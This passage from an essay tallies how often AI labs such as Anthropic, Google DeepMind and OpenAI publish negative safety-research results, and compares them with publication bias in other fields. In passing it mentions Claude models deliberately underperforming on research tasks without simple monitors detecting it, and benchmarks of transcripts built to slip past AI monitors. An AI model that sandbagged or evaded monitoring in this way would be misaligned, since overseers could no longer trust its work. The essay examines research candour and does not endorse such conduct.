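| None of these, or no result given | 11 | Techniques for detecting lies, with no word on how well they did |

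Besides the study of written reasoning, two methods fell short. One tries to implant beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents, but this only sometimes produces a genuine belief. The other uses AI monitors, which were tested on SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts designed to exploit their blind spots.

Three of these choices are debatable. SLEIGHT-Bench could count as a new tool instead. In another entry, Claude models deliberately did poor work on machine-learning research and simple AI monitors failed to detect it, which is a problem with the models but also a failure of the monitors. A third study found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in developers' specifications for model behavior. Depending on how these three are classified, two to five of the 50 entries (4–10%) report that a method fell short.

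Searching titles for words such as "fails" would not have produced a better count. The only title with that word, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, reports a reassuring result, because the researchers were trying to teach models to evade monitoring.

The count of negative results rises from three to four, or 8%, when the papers' contents are taken into account. In the March 2026 stress test of training without reliable labels, no technique did reliably well. The summary includes only the fact that researchers tried the techniques on new datasets, so the entry was originally counted among the 11 with no clear result.

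Four other entries report failures in mainly positive papers. The post on automated weak-to-strong research describes the method that did not help Claude Sonnet 4, and *Teaching Claude Why* describes the refusal training that barely reduced misbehaviour. *AuditBench* reports that some tools made an investigator less successful, and *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports a concept its method could not find. Adding these brings the total to eight of 50 entries, or 16%, four times the lowest estimate from the summaries. The true figure is probably higher, because these four are just well-known cases and other papers in the list may also contain failures.

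The better figure is 8% or 16%, depending on what counts as a disclosure. Someone deciding whether to try a method needs to be able to find the failure, and a reader of the index would find three or four. All eight should count when judging whether Anthropic's researchers are honest about their experiments.

The blog also covers only part of Anthropic's output. The company's interpretability researchers publish elsewhere, so the blog's index omits the company's loss of confidence in readable neurons and its mixed results on steering with named features. The findings about Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests appeared in a system card instead.

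### Google DeepMind and the other labs

Arb Research's annual guide to the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind for that year, four of which are strategies or agendas. Of the other ten, two mention a failure or difficulty in the title: the March post on sparse autoencoders and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A third, *Steering Gemini Using BIDPO Vectors*, has a neutral title but a largely negative result. The share of negative results is therefore 20% by title and 30% by content. One of the strategies, a December post in which the interpretability team gave up on full reverse-engineering, also describes an abandoned direction. Counting it would raise the share to four out of 11, or 36%.

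These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are no basis for ranking the two companies. Reclassifying one output would change Google DeepMind's share by about ten percentage points. Arb Research also chose which outputs to list, spent only about two hours on each entry in its guide, and says it deliberately tracks things that did not work out, whereas Anthropic's index has no such filter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, made three of the four disclosures, so the high share may reflect that team's habits more than company policy.

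The same guide lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. OpenAI is hard to assess by counting papers because much of its public safety work now appears in system cards of about 60 pages, where individual limitations have no title or abstract of their own.

The guide lists no safety outputs for xAI and describes the company's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse. Meta has its own alignment researchers but describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research. Arb Research writes that Chinese AI companies often do not try to make their models safe and that many release model weights as soon as training ends, although academic safety research in China is growing.

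If a lab publishes no safety research, the share of its published results that are negative is undefined. Readers can therefore compare candour only between labs that already publish a good deal, and a lab can look worse by publishing more. For example, readers can ask what happened to the failures behind Anthropic's 27 reported successes, but they can't usefully ask this about a company with no publications.

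The publication habits of a few companies matter to other researchers because so many build on their work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 64 generative AI papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for shared authorship. Other researchers cite these few papers heavily. Companies dominate citations in safety and reliability research even more than in generative AI research as a whole.

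### Fields with better evidence

In ordinary scientific publishing, positive results are more likely to appear than negative ones, a pattern known as publication bias. Lee cites a review of more than 4,600 papers from many fields, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. A high share alone does not prove that negative results went unpublished, since researchers might be good at choosing ideas that work.

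Some psychology journals accept registered reports, in which they review a study's question and methods before anyone knows the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains that a journal that accepts such a plan will publish the study whatever it finds. Lee describes a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did.

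This gap allows a rough estimate of how many negative results are missing. Suppose the registered reports show the true mix, 44 positive results for every 56 negative ones, and journals publish every positive result. If 96% of the ordinary literature is positive, those 44 positive results would have only about two negative ones beside them. The other 54 would have gone unpublished, or become positive when researchers changed the analysis. On these assumptions, about 97% of negative results are never published as negative.

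The estimate rests on generous assumptions. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as surprising findings they want to recheck, which would lower the share of positive results for reasons unrelated to bias. The estimate applies even less well to AI labs. A psychology experiment usually tests a stated hypothesis once, while engineers can keep adjusting a method until it works, and the final success is real even if ten earlier versions failed. Labs can also post results on their own websites without persuading a journal. In safety research, an alarming discovery about a model can build a researcher's reputation, which gives researchers a reason to publish some bad news.

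Research on simulating fluids with machine learning is a closer match because it also compares new methods with baselines. McGreivy and Hakim sampled abstracts from the wider field of using machine learning to solve partial differential equations. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Anthropic's safety researchers do a little better on this measure, since at least one of their 50 summaries, the one on written reasoning, reports only a shortcoming.

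McGreivy and Hakim also found a group of papers in which the unreported result was already known. Specialists know that physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to obey the equations they solve, are much slower than ordinary methods on standard problems. Of 60 papers that used these networks, only seven compared speeds anywhere in the text, and five did so in the abstract. Of 76 papers that reported beating ordinary methods, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

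88% of the papers with a slower method left out the comparison that would have shown it was slower. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of bias but not proof, because other factors could have contributed, though they are not sure which. Still, the figure measures omissions directly, without estimating how many experiments failed. A similar study of AI safety would need a set of published methods that specialists agree are worse than a simple baseline. It could then count how many of the original papers included that baseline. Sparse autoencoders might eventually provide such a set.

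*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes the publication of negative results in AI as rare. Machine-learning researchers do have places to publish them. Karl and colleagues point to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for unexpected negative results at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

### Experiments that left little trace

Even a report about a failure can omit other failures. In Google DeepMind's posts on how a model recalls athletes' sports, the researchers wrote that they had also studied small networks trained to memorise random labels, and referred readers to the fourth post for details. Readers found no such experiments there. When one asked, the researchers explained privately that they had run several but left them out because the results were uniformly negative. The reader added this to a public comment in January 2024, a few weeks after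 the posts appeared.

The team probably left these experiments out because it judged that several more failures of the same kind would not interest anyone. It was not hiding bad news, since the whole series described a project that had fallen short. The omission is reasonable for a single write-up, but another group deciding whether to study memorisation in small networks would have wanted to know what the team had tried. Readers can tell that something was left out only because a stray sentence mentioned the experiments.

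When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the early literature on sparse autoencoders in 2025, they were surprised to find only two studies in which the method had failed to help on a practical task. In one, it did not help remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model. In the other, individual neurons separated facts about geography better than the autoencoder's latents did. They cited only three successes, each based on a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied.

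The record of practical tests contained only three successes and two failures. It was probably this short because few people had run such tests, though some failed tests may have gone unpublished. Researchers had written many papers on making autoencoders more accurate or reducing the compute needed to train them, but few on whether they outperformed other methods. Once researchers began comparing autoencoders with strong baselines, Stanford, Google DeepMind, and Kantamneni and colleagues quickly reported negative results. A low number of disclosures can therefore mean either that a field is hiding its failures or that it has not yet looked for them.

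### Teams that closed

When a company closes a research team, the team's unfinished projects may never be written up. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety or the company's mission, and there is a dispute over whether it closed a fourth.

The Superalignment team had the most research to account for. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan, as its leaders left. Fortune (2024) reported that the company would merge the team into its wider research. The team had already published its weak-to-strong paper, including the poor results on chat preferences, and OpenAI continued to publish interpretability research. Outsiders cannot learn from separate papers like these what else the team had started, or which projects ended because they failed and which because people left. According to Arb Research, OpenAI has named no successor to the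 team.

The AGI Readiness team studied how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to continue his work with fewer constraints (Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team. One colleague who left soon afterwards had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and whether AI might be sentient. Much of this was policy work, which can be unfinished or ignored but does not usually produce a negative result in the sense of a method losing to a baseline.

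Despite its name, OpenAI's disbanded Mission Alignment team should not count as an abandoned line of alignment research. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so it may have had no research results to disclose. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist".

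The disputed case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas now hold the team's responsibilities, but they disagree about whether those staff are still one team.

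None of these teams is known to have closed because a method failed. Press coverage describes departures, reassignments and, for Preparedness, streamlining before the company goes public. The closures therefore don't belong on a list of negative results, but unreported negative results may well have been lost when the teams closed.

### Delays

Labs rarely give the date an experiment failed, so the delay before disclosure is known in only a few cases, and only approximately. In 2019, Elizabeth Barnes found a bad argument about water pipes that she could not refute, and OpenAI's debate team published the general problem in December 2020. The delay was at least a year, though the team spent much of it testing new rules and working out what the problem was.

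The Gemini steering report came out faster. Google released the second version of Gemini 1.5 in September 2024, and the team announced in January 2025 that its promising results no longer held with the new version. Lessons about strategy took longer to disclose. Nanda said in December 2025 that he had learned little from his team's work in the first half of 2024, although that team had disclosed part of the problem in March 2025.

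Delays of this length can distort a count even if a lab eventually publishes everything. Suppose a lab ran 20 projects last year and 40 this year, and half failed each year. If it publishes successes at once and failures a year later, this year's publications will report 20 successes and ten failures. Only a third of them will report a failure, although half of this year's projects failed. Safety research has been growing, so the most recent months of any count, including the one from Anthropic's index, probably contain too few failures.
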